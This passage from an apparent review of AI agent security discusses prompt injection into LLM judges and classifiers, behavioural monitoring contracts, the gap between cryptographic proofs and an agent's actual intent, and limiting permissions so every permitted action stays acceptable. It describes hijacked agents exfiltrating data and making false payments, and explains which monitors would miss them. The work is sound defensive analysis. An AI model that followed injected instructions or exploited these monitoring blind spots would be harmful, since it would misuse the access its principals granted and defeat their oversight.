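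A larger language model could take in that information and would probably make fewer mistakes than Patil's small one. But, like the judge in Kairos, it would be vulnerable to injection through the material it has to read. Patil's service avoids part of the problem because its model can only choose among three labels and can't carry out instructions. An attacker can still look for wording that gets the label they want, as the paraphrased attacks did.

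### Watching how an agent behaves

Another approach is to monitor an agent's behaviour for changes over time. Otsuka and colleagues describe Agent Behavioral Contracts, formal lists of what an agent must and must not do. Software enforces the list while the agent runs and can shut the agent down if it breaks a rule. A separate protocol, CAEP, lets an identity provider warn services immediately about an unusual session or a stolen credential, so they don't keep accepting a token until it expires. Otsuka and colleagues suggest connecting the two systems, so that an agent showing signs of a hijack loses its credentials. They don't report how often such monitoring detects a hijacked agent.

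How well monitoring works depends heavily on what it measures. Suppose Alice's firm makes 10,000 payments a year, 200 of them to accounts it has never paid before, and five of those 200 are false. An alarm triggered by unusual sequences of calls would miss all five, because a false payment uses the same calls as a genuine one. An alarm on every new account would catch all five, with 195 false alarms, which is a manageable number for a firm to check by phone.

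Behavioural monitoring should work better against a lasting hijack, such as an agent that copies a few customer records every night, than against a single false payment. A bank could also notice several firms suddenly paying the same new account, though perhaps only after the first of them had lost money. Monitoring also requires firms to see what their agents do. In a 2026 industry survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, organisations monitored or secured an average of 47.1% of their agents, and only 24.4% of organisations had full visibility of communication between agents.

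### Whether anyone can prove intent

Otsuka and colleagues call the underlying problem the "semantic intent gap". They consider it a category error to infer a correct purpose from correct cryptography. In their example, an injected instruction leads an agent to steal data from a database it has permission to use. A trusted execution environment confirms that the agent's code is unaltered. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the data behind it, shows that the agent had permission to open the database. Both proofs are valid, but neither shows why the agent took the data.

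Otsuka and colleagues leave open whether cryptography could ever prove intent, or whether people and institutions have to take over at this point. One of their suggestions is to extend SVIP, an existing method that uses a model's internal activity to verify which model produced an output, to cover behaviour as well. They acknowledge that SVIP currently can't show whether the model's reasoning has been corrupted.

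Other work seems more optimistic. AP2's documentation says that transactions need "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent", and Goswami describes tokens that bind actions to verifiable user intent. Much of this disagreement comes from how "intent" is defined. For AP2 it means a statement that the user signed, and for Goswami it means a registered workflow. Cryptography can show that an action matches either of these, but not that the statement captured what the user wanted or that the agent is still pursuing it.

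Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, take a more limited approach. They distinguish proof of an agent's identity, proof that a particular request is authorised, and proof that links the request to what actually runs. They regard connecting these proofs as an open problem. Solving it would prevent attacks that swap one part for another, but it would not stop the false payment in Alice's case, where the parts already match.

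A different reply is that nobody needs to prove intent if every action an agent can take is acceptable. Let I be the set of actions Alice intended, A the actions she would find acceptable, and P the actions her agents have permission to take. A proof of intent would have to show, for each action a, that

a ∈ I.

The reply asks only that

P ⊆ A,

which means that every permitted action is an acceptable one. A firm can check this before the agents start work, and it remains true if an attacker hijacks all of them. For instance, Alice's firm might permit one payment of up to 5,000 a month to each registered account. Alice wouldn't have intended an early payment or an overpayment to a supplier, but she could put it right with a phone call.

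This is a strong argument for payments, and Patil's results support it, since the fixed rules were enough on their own in that test. It is harder to apply when the same action can be acceptable for one purpose and not for another. The agency with the veterans' data would have to list approved partners, and even then the rule wouldn't control what they did with the data. For open-ended work such as research or correspondence, a set P that excluded every harmful action would probably exclude much of the useful work as well. Surapani and colleagues reach a related conclusion about agent identity. They think it requires a combination of credentials, structured limits on the task and provenance, and they regard enforcing that combination at the speed agents work as an unsolved problem.

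Even for payments, the firm has to check that P ⊆ A again whenever it registers a new account.
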